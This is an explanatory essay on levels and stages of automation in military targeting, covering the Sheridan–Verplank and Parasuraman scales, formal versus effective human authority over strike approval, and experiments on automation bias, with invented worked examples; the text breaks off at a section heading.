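# Levels and Stages of Automation in Military Decisions: Sensing, Assessment, Decision and Weapon Release

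## The ten levels and the four stages

Levels and stages of automation are two ways of describing how people and machines divide work. Both come from human-factors research, the study of how people operate machines. The level is how much of a task the machine performs, and the stage is which part it performs: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing what to do, or doing it. Engineers worked out the levels for underwater robots, and psychologists and engineers added the stages largely for air traffic control. Researchers have since applied both to air defences, drones and targeting software.

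In the targeting cycle, armed forces find a possible target, identify it, approve it, attack it and check the result. Machines now do much of the finding and identifying, while in many systems a person still gives the approval. But software may already have chosen which objects appear on that person's screen, labelled one of them hostile and placed it at the top of a list. We can't judge how much the person decides without knowing what the machine has already done, and levels and stages of automation give us terms for recording that.

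### Ten levels, from an undersea robot arm

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Man-Machine Systems Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reviewed what engineers knew about running underwater vehicles from a distance in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). The review covered tasks such as searching the seabed, recovering objects and working a mechanical arm, and came out of fifteen months of work under a US Navy contract.

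Divers were reaching depths at which the work killed them, but nobody could yet build a robot that would do an unfamiliar job on the seabed on its own. Supervisory control was the compromise, in which a person sets the goal and the conditions, a computer runs the task for a short while, and the person watches and steps in when necessary.

One manipulator system at the same laboratory could take a nut off a bolt this way. The operator recorded the position of the nut, the strength of the grip and the turn of the wrist, and then had the arm pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the thread and the program repeated. Otherwise the nut was free and the program ended. The operator chose the threshold once, and the computer then applied it without an order for each turn of the wrist.

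Sheridan and Verplank proposed the levels to counter a popular notion that systems either were automated or were not, as Sheridan explains in his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. Their list applies to one decision at a time and sets out intermediate levels between the two extremes.

Sheridan later revised the list with two psychologists, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) kept the ten steps but reworded several of them. Most later writers reproduce the 2000 version but credit it to 1978, which hides some real differences. The two lists, in plain words, are as follows.

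| Level | Sheridan and Verplank, 1978 | Parasuraman and colleagues, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help; the person makes all decisions and takes all actions |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person is free to ignore | The computer cuts the options down to a few |
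| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person with plenty of time to stop it | The computer allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts |
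| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | The computer acts and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports if it judges that the person should know | The computer acts and informs the person only if it judges that it should |
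| 10 | The computer judges whether to do the job at all and, if it does, whether to report it | The computer decides everything, acts alone and ignores the person |

At level 1 of the 1978 list, the computer still carries out the human's order, whereas in the 2000 list it does nothing. The computer first suggests a single option at level 3 in the 1978 list. In the 2000 list this moves to level 4, and at level 3 the computer offers a shortlist. Level 10 is harsher in the 2000 list because the computer ignores the human entirely, while the 1978 wording only allows it to keep its actions to itself.

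For weapons, the most important change is at level 6. Sheridan and Verplank gave the person plenty of time to stop the machine, while the 2000 table gives a limited time with no minimum. Under the newer wording, a ten-minute veto window and a four-second one are both level 6, though in four seconds an operator can do little more than notice that the window has opened.

### Where a shot needs a yes, and where it needs a no

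Most arguments about weapons concern the middle of the list, levels 4 to 6. Suppose an air-defence computer has picked out one aircraft to shoot down. At level 4, the computer suggests the target, and the operator has to set up and fire the shot. At level 5, the computer fires if the operator approves. At level 6, the computer announces that it will fire and does so unless the operator stops it in time.

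The computer chooses the same aircraft at levels 4, 5 and 6. At level 4 the operator must prepare the shot, which takes time and attention, and may have second thoughts while doing so. Level 5 requires only a single key press, which leaves fewer chances to reconsider. Between levels 5 and 6 the default reverses. If the operator does nothing because they are confused, busy with another screen or cut off by a broken radio link, the missile stays unfired at level 5 but is launched at level 6.

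Parasuraman and colleagues drew the same contrast with an example from air traffic control. A system that warns a controller of two aircraft on conflicting courses and proposes a way to separate them is at level 4. If it carries out its own solution unless the controller intervenes, it is at level 6.

### Why one scale was too few

MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* reprints the table of 2000 under the title "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection". The ten levels rank ways of choosing and starting an action, and do not cover anything that happens before there is a choice to make.

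Two operators can therefore work at the same level with very different information. Suppose the computer gives each of them a single suggestion, which puts both at level 4. One also has the raw radar picture and can see how faint and jumpy the track is. The other sees only a red symbol labelled "hostile". A machine has done far more of the interpretation for the second operator, but the ten levels don't record this difference.

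The gap had shown up in air traffic control. A US National Research Council panel, chaired by Wickens, spent the 1990s studying how far to automate the controller's job. According to its second report, *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), its first had set out a ten-level scale for decision and action selection. By the second report, the panel no longer found a single scale sufficient and described automation along three dimensions: acquiring and integrating information, selecting a decision and action, and implementing the action.

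Parasuraman and colleagues split the information dimension in two, which gave them four stages. They based the stages on a simple model of human thought, in which a person takes in a signal, perceives it and holds it in working memory, decides, and responds. A machine can take over any of these functions, and the degree of automation can differ for each.

### From sensing to weapon release

**Information acquisition** is the sensing stage. At low levels of automation, the machine only moves the sensor, as when a radar sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern. At higher levels, it also organises the incoming information. Parasuraman and colleagues give two examples from air traffic control. In one, electronic flight strips, the labels controllers use to keep track of aircraft, are arranged by priority. In the other, a radar display highlights an aircraft with a potential problem. Highlighting leaves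 everything else on the screen, whereas filtering, a stronger form of automation, shows the operator only the items the machine has selected. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished the two because they expected highlighting and filtering to affect people differently.

In **information analysis**, which in military terms is assessment, the machine starts to interpret information. A simple system might project the future path of a nearby aircraft on a cockpit display, while a more advanced one combines several measurements into a single value. Parasuraman and colleagues also describe an aid for airports with converging runways, so that the controller doesn't have to imagine one aircraft's approach path laid over another's. In a military system, this stage labels a radar track a "probable fighter" or turns speed, height and heading into a threat score.

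**Decision selection** differs from analysis because it takes into account how good or bad the possible outcomes would be. Judging that an aircraft is probably hostile is an inference, which can be right or wrong. Deciding whether a battery should shoot it down also depends on how bad it would be to kill the wrong people and how bad to let a bomber through. A machine that recommends the shot has some weighing of those harms built into it, even if its designers never wrote the weights down. The ten levels apply to this stage. The paper's example of level 4 is the ground-proximity warning in an airliner, which tells the pilot to pull up but leaves the pilot free to ignore it. Its example of level 7 is a system then under development for combat aircraft, which takes the controls if the pilot fails to react.

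**Action implementation** means carrying out the action that a person or machine has chosen. At this stage, the machine replaces the human hand or voice. For example, a photocopier's user can sort and staple the pages by hand or leave one or both jobs to the machine. In air traffic control, a controller can hand an aircraft over to the next sector with a single key press. The military counterpart is weapon release, including the aiming before it and the guidance after it.

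The last step of the targeting cycle, checking the result, does not need a fifth stage because it repeats sensing and assessment, applied to the effects of the strike.

### Writing a stage profile

Each stage can have its own degree of automation, so four ratings describe a system better than one. Parasuraman and colleagues, for example, rated THAAD, the US Army's system against ballistic missiles, as fairly highly automated in acquisition, analysis and decision selection but low in action implementation, because a person keeps complete control over execution. That last rating is based on the launch. The interceptor steers itself after it leaves the tube, so the rating would be higher if the flight counted as part of the action.

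Disagreements like this one are easier to settle when the ratings are defined. In the paper, each stage is an unmarked continuous line from low to high, so any cut-offs are a convention. The cut-offs below stay close to the paper's examples.

| Stage | Military counterpart | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Sensing | A person directs the sensor and searches | The machine searches, sorts and highlights; everything stays visible | The machine searches and filters; only selected items appear |
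| Information analysis | Assessment | A person interprets; the machine at most projects a track forward | The machine combines several measurements into one score | The machine identifies the object or summarises the situation |
| Decision selection | Decision | Levels 1 to 3 | Levels 4 to 6 | Levels 7 to 10 |
| Action implementation | Weapon release | A person aims, fires and guides | A person or a computer gives the order, the machine launches, and a person can still steer or abort | The machine completes the attack with no further human input |

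An invented example shows how to fill in the profile. A small missile battery guards an airfield. Its radar searches in all directions, and the software filters out anything slower than 100 kilometres an hour to keep birds off the screen, so the automation of acquisition is high. The software then gives each remaining object a threat score from 0 to 100, based on its speed, height and heading and whether it answers a friendly radio signal, so analysis is moderate. The computer suggests one target, which makes decision moderate (level 4). If the operator agrees, he selects a launcher, enters the target and turns a key. The launcher fires, and he can still destroy the missile in flight. These steps make action moderate as well.

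After an update from the manufacturer, the operator can accept the suggestion and fire by pressing one key, which moves the decision stage to level 5. A further setting, meant for mass attacks, has the computer fire after eight seconds unless the operator cancels, which is level 6. "Moderate" covers all three versions, so the decision stage needs its number as well. A crew member watching the battery from outside would notice no difference, because the radar, launcher and missiles are the same. An officer might change the level from a menu.

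If the crew switches off the speed filter, automation of the first stage, acquisition, drops from high to moderate. Slow objects appear on the screen, and the operator can for the first time notice a small drone that the software had been treating as a bird. Because the decision level stays the same, someone who knew only that level would miss the change.

### How much to automate

Parasuraman and colleagues offered the model as "an objective basis for deciding which system functions should be automated", and to what extent. In their procedure, the designer takes each stage separately, proposes a degree of automation for it, and asks how that would affect the person who has to work with the result. They write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". When a machine takes over the search for targets, for example, the operator becomes its supervisor, which is a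 different job with its own kinds of failure.

The procedure has four tests of the effect on the operator:

- Mental workload is the reason most people give for automating at all. A display that predicts where an aircraft is going saves the operator some arithmetic. But a function that is awkward to switch on, or that needs a lot of typing first, can add work, and often does so at the busiest moment.
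- Situation awareness means knowing what is going on and what is about to happen. People tend to notice changes less well when somebody or something else makes them.
- Complacency sets in when a machine is nearly always right. The operator stops checking it, particularly with other tasks to attend to, and then misses the rare occasion when it is wrong.
- Skill loss follows from lack of practice. It may go unnoticed for years, until the machine fails and somebody has to do the job by hand.

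A designer raises the degree of automation at a stage until these effects become unacceptable, and that point is the stage's upper limit. There may also be a lower limit if people cope badly without help.

Two further tests can then change the limit. One is reliability, because automation helps the operator only if it mostly works. The other is the risk of a wrong action, which combines how likely the error is with how much harm it would do. If the result looks poor, the designer repeats the process. The authors were therefore more willing to automate the information stages heavily than to automate risky decisions.

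For the invented battery, the procedure might begin with trials showing that crews catch most of the computer's mistaken suggestions at levels 4 and 5 but very few at level 6, because eight seconds is too short to look at anything else. That would set the upper limit at level 5. Because a wrong shot would kill an aircrew and could not be undone, the designer would then lower the limit to level 4, where the operator has more to do before the missile launches.

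Slow decisions can also do harm, as the authors partly acknowledge. They accept a high level of decision automation where a person has no time to respond, such as when a nuclear reactor drops its control rods by itself in a serious failure. A missile five seconds from the airfield seems rather similar, but a battery that fires needlessly may kill people who posed no danger, while a needless reactor shutdown only loses some electricity. The need for speed then conflicts with the need to avoid false alarms. The procedure makes the designer consider both but contains no formula for weighing them, so whoever sets the limit must make that judgement.

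### What the models leave open

The paper that proposed the four stages describes them as a simplification, since people go on perceiving while they decide and often act in order to find out more. The stages can be hard to separate in machines too. The battery's threat score looks like analysis, but somebody had to decide how much weight to give a missing radio reply, and that choice reflects a view about which mistakes are worse. Sorting the tracks by arrival time only organises them, while sorting them by threat adds an interpretation to the display. Two careful people could rate the same ranked list differently, so a profile is more useful if each rating comes with a description of what the machine does.

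The model defines ten levels for the decision stage only. Acquisition, analysis and action each have a scale from low to high with no fixed number of steps, so "analysis level 7" means nothing unless somebody first defines the other levels. The ten decision levels also measure different things. Levels 1 to 4 describe who narrows the options, levels 5 and 6 describe what triggers the action, and levels 7 to 10 mostly describe whether the operator is told. A weapon that fires by itself and reports every shot therefore ranks below one that fires by itself without reporting, although the effect on the target is the same. The numbers only rank the levels, and the step from 4 to 5 need not be as large as the step from 5 to 6.

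Sheridan grew wary of how people used his list. Canellas and Haga (2020), who criticise the official levels for self-driving cars, quote him as explaining in 2018 that the levels were never "a prescription for designing automation". This seems slightly at odds with the 2000 paper, which he co-wrote and which offers design advice. The two are compatible if the list is only a description and the advice lies in the procedure built around it, but many readers have taken a level on the list as a recommendation.

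A more serious doubt is whether anyone can predict how a given profile will affect the operator, as the design procedure requires. Jamieson and Skraaning reviewed twenty years of realistic simulator studies, in which operators ran complex industrial processes, and concluded that human-factors models were "of questionable predictive value". They want research to move closer to the problems that designers of real systems face. An air-defence post under attack is surely no more orderly than an industrial control room. It is therefore safer to use a stage profile to record what the machine does and what it leaves to the crew. Testing can then show how well a particular crew supervises the machine.

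Military researchers still used the models. Robert Taylor, a British defence researcher, wrote a paper for NATO in 2002 on human control over increasingly autonomous systems. He had helped to develop a scheme for fighter pilots called Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT). It reduces the ten levels to six, from full command by the pilot to full automation. Two of the six resemble two of the original ten. In one, the computer acts if the pilot authorises it, and in the other, it acts unless the pilot revokes the action.

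PACT also lets the pilot assign a level to each task before take-off, and the levels can change in flight under rules the pilot has already accepted. This complicates approval, because a pilot who agrees before take-off that the computer may act unless revoked has given a kind of consent to everything it then does, hours before any specific action arises.

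## How an early stage can settle what a person later approves

If software has already chosen what appears on the screen and how to label it, an officer who approves strikes one at a time can be in much the same position as the pilot who consents before take-off. The officer can still stop an attack by refusing to approve it, but requiring that approval may change very little.

Formal authority is the recognised right to approve or refuse an action. Effective authority is actual influence over the outcome, and it belongs to the party whose judgement the result follows. A person who has formal authority but whose judgement hardly changes the outcome has only nominal control.

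### Approving what somebody else has worked out

The distinction comes from the economics of firms. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated the right to decide from effective control over decisions, which they call real authority. For example, shareholders have formal power over a company's board, but the top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often approve whatever the company's divisions propose. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or neglecting a duty, because the people lower down know more about the projects, and those above them usually do better by accepting a proposal than by guessing at an alternative.

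In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look alike at first. At least one would do serious damage, so a superior who knows nothing will not pick at random. Both can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. Call the superior's chance of finding out E and the subordinate's chance e. If the superior finds out, she picks her own favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because on average it brings her a share α of B. The share α measures how well their interests agree. Before the cost of her own effort, she can expect

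E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

The term after the plus sign is what she gains by rubber-stamping his proposals. Suppose she finds out in one case out of five and he does in nine out of ten. She has formal authority over every case, but she settles only 20% of them by her own judgement. He in effect settles 72%, and in the remaining 8% neither has anything to propose.

The formula also gives the reward for checking, which is (1 − αe) × B. As the subordinate becomes better informed and more like-minded, α and e approach 1 and the reward shrinks towards zero. A good subordinate therefore gets less supervision, and it is sensible for the superior to give less. Overload and urgency have a similar effect. A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, and one with a short deadline makes only a cursory check, or none if α is high enough. Aghion and Tirole mention the outside examiners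 of a thesis, who usually have to accept it if they become involved only once it is finished.

An officer at the end of a targeting cycle is in a similar position to the late examiner. Software has no career to advance, so α now stands for how often its choice matches the one a well-informed officer would make. The comparison fits less well in two respects, both of which make matters worse for weapons. In the model, a subordinate who doesn't know the answer admits it and recommends nothing, whereas the international-relations scholar Ingvild Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, lists an inability to admit ignorance among the typical traits of AI systems. The model also includes only the gains and losses of the superior and the subordinate. The worst harm from a wrong strike falls on people outside the organisation, so an approval that makes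 sense for a busy officer may be terrible for them.

### The case for automating the early stages heavily

Modern sensors pick up more than any crew can examine properly, so a person or a machine has to reduce it, and a tired analyst can miss things just as a machine can. The 2000 paper that introduced the four stages accepts very high automation of acquisition and analysis, provided that operators can still see the raw data and know how often the machine is wrong. It also calls for a deliberate human act at the end. Having to carry out the action, rather than just watch it, gives the person a last chance to catch an error before it takes effect.

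Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, applied this advice to soldiers who supervise several robotic vehicles at once. They would automate the first two stages to a very high level if necessary, but keep decision automation at a moderate level unless its designers can assure very high reliability, which they think is rare. They reason that information automation leaves the person to judge how good each course of action is. They write that it is "in some sense 'neutral'" about the best decision and does not hide the raw data. A soldier who has to weigh the options may be more likely to notice an odd figure than one who receives a finished answer, and experiments with simulated battles support this.

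Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Prediction and Judgment*. They argue that machine learning makes statistical prediction cheaper, which raises the value of good data and clear judgement. Armies would then need more judgement about what to do with the predictions, so greater reliance on AI would make people more important in war. An earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, which correspond fairly closely to the four stages. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in an image is a truck, and judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth.

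Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that the personnel near the front who supply that judgement have to see the predictions, assess whether the data behind them are reliable, and decide whether acting on them serves the mission. They think automation has the advantage where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. Targeting error is their example of what goes wrong when the goal is clear but the data are sparse.

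This is a good argument that armies will need judgement, but it doesn't follow that they will have enough of it. An army that multiplies its predictions without adding reviewers gets less judgement per prediction, however highly it values judgement.

### What happens before anyone is asked

The first argument against heavy early automation is that it can limit what the person sees. Suppose a drone films a street in which a truck stands beside a crowded bus. A highlighting system outlines the truck in red without changing the rest of the picture. A filtering system sends the officer only a cropped image of the truck, labelled "launcher". An officer with the highlighted picture can disagree about the truck and can also see the bus. With the cropped image, the officer cannot see the bus, which is the best reason to refuse, or any real launcher further down the street that the software missed.

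Highlighting therefore meets the condition about raw data, and filtering meets it only if the officer can switch the filter off and has a reason to do so. An enemy may also exploit the filter. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect opponents of an AI-equipped force to change the problem its systems have learned to solve. An enemy who learned of the invented airfield battery's speed filter, for example, would send slow drones. The filter would hide them from the operator, so a rule requiring the operator to approve every shot would not help against them.

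Labels and rankings are harder to deal with because they look like information. Software set to label a vehicle a launcher at 60% confidence will report many more launchers than software set to 90%. Choosing the threshold means deciding how many wrong labels to tolerate for each launcher found. Bode argues more generally that designers build value-laden choices into AI systems, and that focusing on the human at the end draws attention away from earlier work such as preparing the data.

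Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo claim that an unranked list of options, with distances and other details beside each one, is neutral. But in one of the experiments they report, a prioritised list of all the options counts as a low form of decision automation. By that classification, a targeting tool that ranks what to attack already automates part of the third stage, decision, even if it never recommends a strike.

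The length and order of a machine's list can also determine which items a person reviews. If the list holds more items than a reviewer can examine, the reviewer starts at the top and stops when time runs out. The items below that point go unreviewed, so the ranking acts as a filter, even though every item is available and the designers can truthfully say that they hid nothing.

Early selection does not by itself make the later approval meaningless. Long before computers, intelligence officers discarded most reports, labelled the rest and put the urgent ones on top, and no general expected to read everything. But a general can ask an intelligence officer why a report is on the pile and what is missing from it. Different officers will also make different mistakes, whereas one piece of software repeats the same mistake wherever the same pattern occurs, and does so much faster than anyone can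 ask about it.

### Ten thousand objects and one reviewer

An invented example shows how much the early stages settle and how much they leave to the reviewer. Sensors record 10,000 objects, including 200 valid targets. The software lists 258 of these objects, of which 160 are valid targets and 98 are mistakes. A reviewer checks the list, and the force strikes everything the reviewer approves.

The software sorts 9,862 of the 10,000 objects correctly, an accuracy of 98.6%, but 98 of the 258 listed items are wrong, which is 38%. The list is much less accurate than the sorting overall because valid targets are rare, so a mistake that affects only 1% of the 9,800 other objects still puts 98 of them on the list. Telling operators the error rate, as the 2000 paper requires, does not protect anyone if they are given the rate for all objects instead of the rate for the list.

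The reviewer approves 95% of the valid items, or 152 of them. The result depends on b, the share of invalid items the reviewer also approves. The last row of the table adds a reviewer who refuses 40% of the list at random.

| Reviewer | Valid items approved | Invalid items approved | Items refused | Wrong strikes as a share of all strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 95% of valid items, b = 0.1 | 152 | 10 | 96 | 6% |
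| Approves 95% of valid items, b = 0.8 | 152 | 78 | 28 | 34% |
| Approves 95% of valid items, b = 0.95 | 152 | 93 | 13 | 38% |
| Refuses 40% of all items at random | 96 | 59 | 103 | 38% |

With b at 0.1, the reviewer has a great deal of effective authority over the listed items, stopping 88 wrong strikes and cutting the error rate from 38% to 6%. With b at 0.95, the reviewer still refuses 13 items, but the approved strikes have the same error rate as the list, so the approval is only nominal control.

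A high refusal rate does not show careful review unless the refusals fall mainly on invalid items. The random reviewer refuses 103 items and the careful one refuses 96, so a log of refusals would make the random reviewer look stricter. Yet 38% of the strikes are still wrong, because the random reviewer refuses valid and invalid items alike. There are fewer wrong strikes than with b at 0.95, but only because there are fewer strikes overall.

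The arithmetic behind this is short. If a is the share of valid items that the reviewer approves, then

wrong strikes ÷ right strikes = (98 ÷ 160) × (b ÷ a)

The software fixes the first fraction and the reviewer controls the second. When a and b are equal, the second fraction is 1, so the approved items have the same error rate as the list. We should expect this when the reviewer sees only the label "launcher" beside each item, because nothing on the screen distinguishes the wrong launchers from the right ones. The final approval can catch errors only if the reviewer has evidence beyond the label.

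To measure its reviewers' b, an armed force would have to mix items with known answers into the list and count how many of the bad ones got through. Refusal figures are much easier to collect, and easier to quote. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word for language that makes a decision system sound safe because a person is somewhere "in the loop". They would ask what that person can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect. They also cite a survey of more than a hundred studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Such a pair can still do better than the machine by itself, but the result means that nobody can assume a low b just because a reviewer is present.

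Whatever the value of b, the reviewer never sees the objects left off the list, which include the 40 missed targets and 9,702 others. Even a perfect reviewer could approve only 160 of the 200 valid targets. A late human check can remove the software's false alarms, which matter most to a civilian beside a wrongly listed truck, but it cannot restore the missed targets, which matter most to soldiers within range of an unlisted launcher.

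Highlighting would put all 10,000 objects back on the screen, but the reviewer would have little time for the unmarked ones. In an eight-hour shift of 28,800 seconds, a reviewer who spends one minute on each of the 258 marked items has 13,320 seconds left for the other 9,742 objects, or about 1.4 seconds each. In that time, the reviewer might notice a missed launcher in the open but would probably not find one under a net.

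With filtering, the reviewer can spend the whole shift on the list, with about 112 seconds per item. That is enough time to open the original footage and look at what surrounds the object. If the list is ten times as long, each item gets about 11 seconds, which may be only enough to read the label and press a key. The reviewer still has the same legal powers and interface, and the raw data may still be available in one click. Accounts of the war in Gaza have described reviews that lasted seconds, so the shorter figure is plausible.

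Better software does not always reduce the number of wrong strikes, because the reviewer may check less. Suppose an update cuts the wrong items on the list from 98 to 40, but the reviewer trusts the list more and b, the share of wrong items approved, rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The number of wrong strikes approved then rises from about 10 to 32. Checking brings less reward when the list has fewer errors, an effect Aghion and Tirole described with a human subordinate in place of the software.

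Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, study the same trade-off from the employer's side. An employer who needs a person to keep learning about the choices is more likely to let that person decide, invests less in the AI's reliability and may even adopt a biased AI. An army could hardly justify a worse target list as a way to keep its reviewers alert. Leaving the decision with the person is easier to defend and close to what advocates of moderate decision automation already recommend.

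### Whether the authority lies with whoever sets the threshold

If the reviewer settles so little, perhaps whoever set the software's cut-off makes the real decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay give a reason to think so. When people can state the exact conditions for an action in advance, one judgement applies to a great many cases, which gives organisations an incentive to concentrate decisions at the top, with the commander setting the conditions and machines applying them.

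The invented list shows how much power this gives. Suppose the software scores every object from 0 to 100 and lists the 258 that score above 70. A commander who wants more targets lowers the cut-off to 50. The list grows to 2,580 items, of which 190 are valid and 2,390 are not. The change adds 30 valid items and 2,292 invalid ones, or about 76 invalid items for each valid one. A reviewer who stayed exactly as careful as before, with b at 0.1, would now approve about 180 valid items and 239 invalid ones, so 57% of the strikes would be wrong, up from 6%. The reviewer would also have 11 seconds for each item instead of 112, and could not stay as careful for long.

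The error rate has risen more than ninefold, although the reviewer has done nothing differently. The person who moved the cut-off has more effective authority over that rate than the person who approves the strikes. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that human authority is effective only where human choices truly shape the outcome, and moving a cut-off can do that.

A commander who lowered the cut-off after seeing the figures of 30 and 2,292 would have made a judgement, however bad, and the strikes would result from it. But if the commander saw only that a setting of 50 could produce "more targets", they approved a proposal without knowing what it contained, like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, but one step higher up. The engineers who supplied the setting may know no more about the battlefield, and the scores depend on how other people labelled the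 training data, perhaps years earlier and for a different region.

A commander who sets a threshold in advance also cannot account for facts that emerge later. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this with medicine. Some diagnoses lead straight to one treatment, so a developer could fix the answer in advance and leave the individual doctor little to do. Diabetes and depression need a doctor who knows the patient, because the right treatment varies so much. The decision to strike a truck seems closer to these cases, since the driver may be a soldier or a farmer, and a bus may pull up beside the truck an hour after the commander sets the threshold. Only someone who looks at the truck shortly before the strike can take the bus into account. The roboticist Noel Sharkey's scale of human control accordingly distinguishes a person who chooses among suggested targets from one who only approves the machine's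 choice.

One person can therefore have authority over a single strike while another has authority over strikes in general. An informed commander may decide how many mistakes the force will tolerate, while a reviewer with time and footage decides whether striking a particular truck would be one of them. Bode describes agency as distributed between people and machines, and says that the balance can shift towards either. Not everyone involved necessarily has a share. If the commander chose the cut-off without seeing the error figures, and the reviewer had 11 seconds and a label, the strike follows neither person's judgement, although both had the formal right to prevent it.

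## Experiments with simulated engagement decisions

Armed forces rarely find out how many bad targets their reviewers approve, because they rarely learn for certain which targets were bad. In a simulated engagement, experimenters set the right answer in advance and deliberately include wrong advice, so they can count how often people follow it.

These experiments mainly concern automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without adequately checking other evidence. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice, for example by firing at a friendly aircraft that the computer has labelled hostile. In an error of omission, the operator misses something because the machine raised no alarm. The experiments on targeting mostly deal with errors of commission.

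### Status information or a recommendation

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* describes an early experiment by Crocoll and Coury (1990), in which participants had to identify and engage targets in a simulated air-defence task with help from an aid that was sometimes wrong. The aid gave some participants status information about the target, which they had to turn into a decision themselves, and gave others a recommended identification. The aid's errors did more harm when it recommended an identification than when it gave status information.

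A participant with a recommendation already has an answer and has to work backwards to check it, which is easy to skip.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo classify the recommendation as decision automation, but identifying a target belongs to the second stage, analysis. If the aid in effect labeled targets "hostile" or "friendly", the experiment is evidence that a wrong label can mislead people before any machine suggests an action.

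### Pairing enemy and friendly units

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a more realistic task and compared more kinds of aid. Participants saw a map of a simulated battlefield showing enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a friendly headquarters. In a second window, they picked the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to fight it. A third window was for communications.

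One of the four aids, the information aid, listed possible pairings with details such as the distance between the units and the distance from headquarters. The other three, the decision aids, ranked the pairings or chose among them.

| Aid | What it showed | Accuracy when the aid was right | Accuracy when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Possible pairings, with distances and other details | Some benefit | No significant loss |
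| Low decision automation | All possible pairings in order of priority | More benefit | Drastic loss |
| Medium decision automation | The best three pairings | More again | Drastic loss |
| High decision automation | The best pairing only | Most benefit | Drastic loss |

Correct advice from the decision aids also made participants significantly faster. An army that wants to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it would therefore have good reason to choose a decision aid, and would usually see the benefit.

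The second row matters most for early automation. The low decision aid listed every pairing in ranked order and left the choice to participants. Accuracy still fell drastically when the ranking was wrong, as it did with the aid that showed a single answer. Keeping all the options visible was not enough to protect participants from a bad ranking, even when the list was short enough to read.

Rovira and colleagues set the aids to be right either 80% or 60% of the time. Wrong advice did more harm at 80%, because participants relied more on the aids that failed less often.

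### Why a better aid does more harm when it errs

A simple model, with invented numbers, separates the harm done by each mistake from the total. Let r be the share of cases in which the aid is right and m the share a person would get right alone. Let c be the share of cases in which the person accepts the advice without checking. In the remaining cases the person ignores the aid and works the answer out. Overall accuracy is then

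r × c + m × (1 − c)

When the aid is wrong, only the second term is left, so accuracy in those cases drops from m to m × (1 − c). The table assumes that people working alone get 80% right and that they check the aid less as it improves.

| Aid | Accepted unchecked (c) | Accuracy when the aid is right | Accuracy when the aid is wrong | Errors in 100 cases | Of these, errors when the aid was wrong |
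|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 20 | – |
| Right 60% of the time | 0.30 | 86% | 56% | 26 | 18 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.70 | 94% | 24% | 20 | 15 |
| Right 95% of the time | 0.95 | 99% | 4% | 6 | 5 |

Each mistake by the 95% aid is far more dangerous than one by the 60% aid, because hardly anyone catches it. But the 95% aid makes so few mistakes that the total number of errors is much lower. The same aid therefore looks worse when a critic quotes only the 4% than when a manufacturer quotes only the six errors.

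The 80% aid in the third row does not change the number of errors, because it is only as reliable as the person working alone. It saves time, but most of the errors are now ones that the machine made and a person approved, which changes who has effective authority.

Bias is also harder to prove under this model. If a person is right 70% of the time and an aid is right 90% of the time, accepting all of the aid's advice unchecked gives the best average result. A large drop in accuracy on the wrong-advice trials then reflects a reasonable policy, like that of the busy superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. Accepting advice unchecked becomes a bias when people check less than the aid's reliability and the harm from a mistake would justify. In targeting, mistakes are so harmful that it can be wrong to skip a check even when it would barely improve the average result.

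The model assumes that people are as good at the cases the machine gets wrong as at those it gets right. In practice, a decoy or a camouflage net may fool both the person and the machine, and then some of the loss on those trials is unrelated to trust.

An aid may be worse than no aid if its reliability is too low. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, citing earlier work by Wickens and Dixon, puts the critical range at 70–75% and adds that people often rely on flawed automation anyway to save effort for other tasks. Participants in the battlefield experiment were right to distrust the 60% reliable aid, which falls below this range. The 80% reliable aid is above the range and was useful on the whole, and people increasingly accept advice from such aids without checking it.

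*Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, a later experiment with the same kind of task, measured checking directly by recording how often participants opened a window to verify the information behind the advice. It compared working by hand with using an aid that was right every time and one that was right 80% of the time, and scored the trials with right and wrong advice separately. People differed in their susceptibility to bias, and a gene that affects an enzyme in the brain's dopamine chemistry helped to identify those who were less susceptible. Armies could similarly log how often reviewers open the original footage. Such a log would identify cases where nobody looked at the footage, but it couldn't prove that a reviewer who opened it had looked properly.

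### Eighteen experiments together

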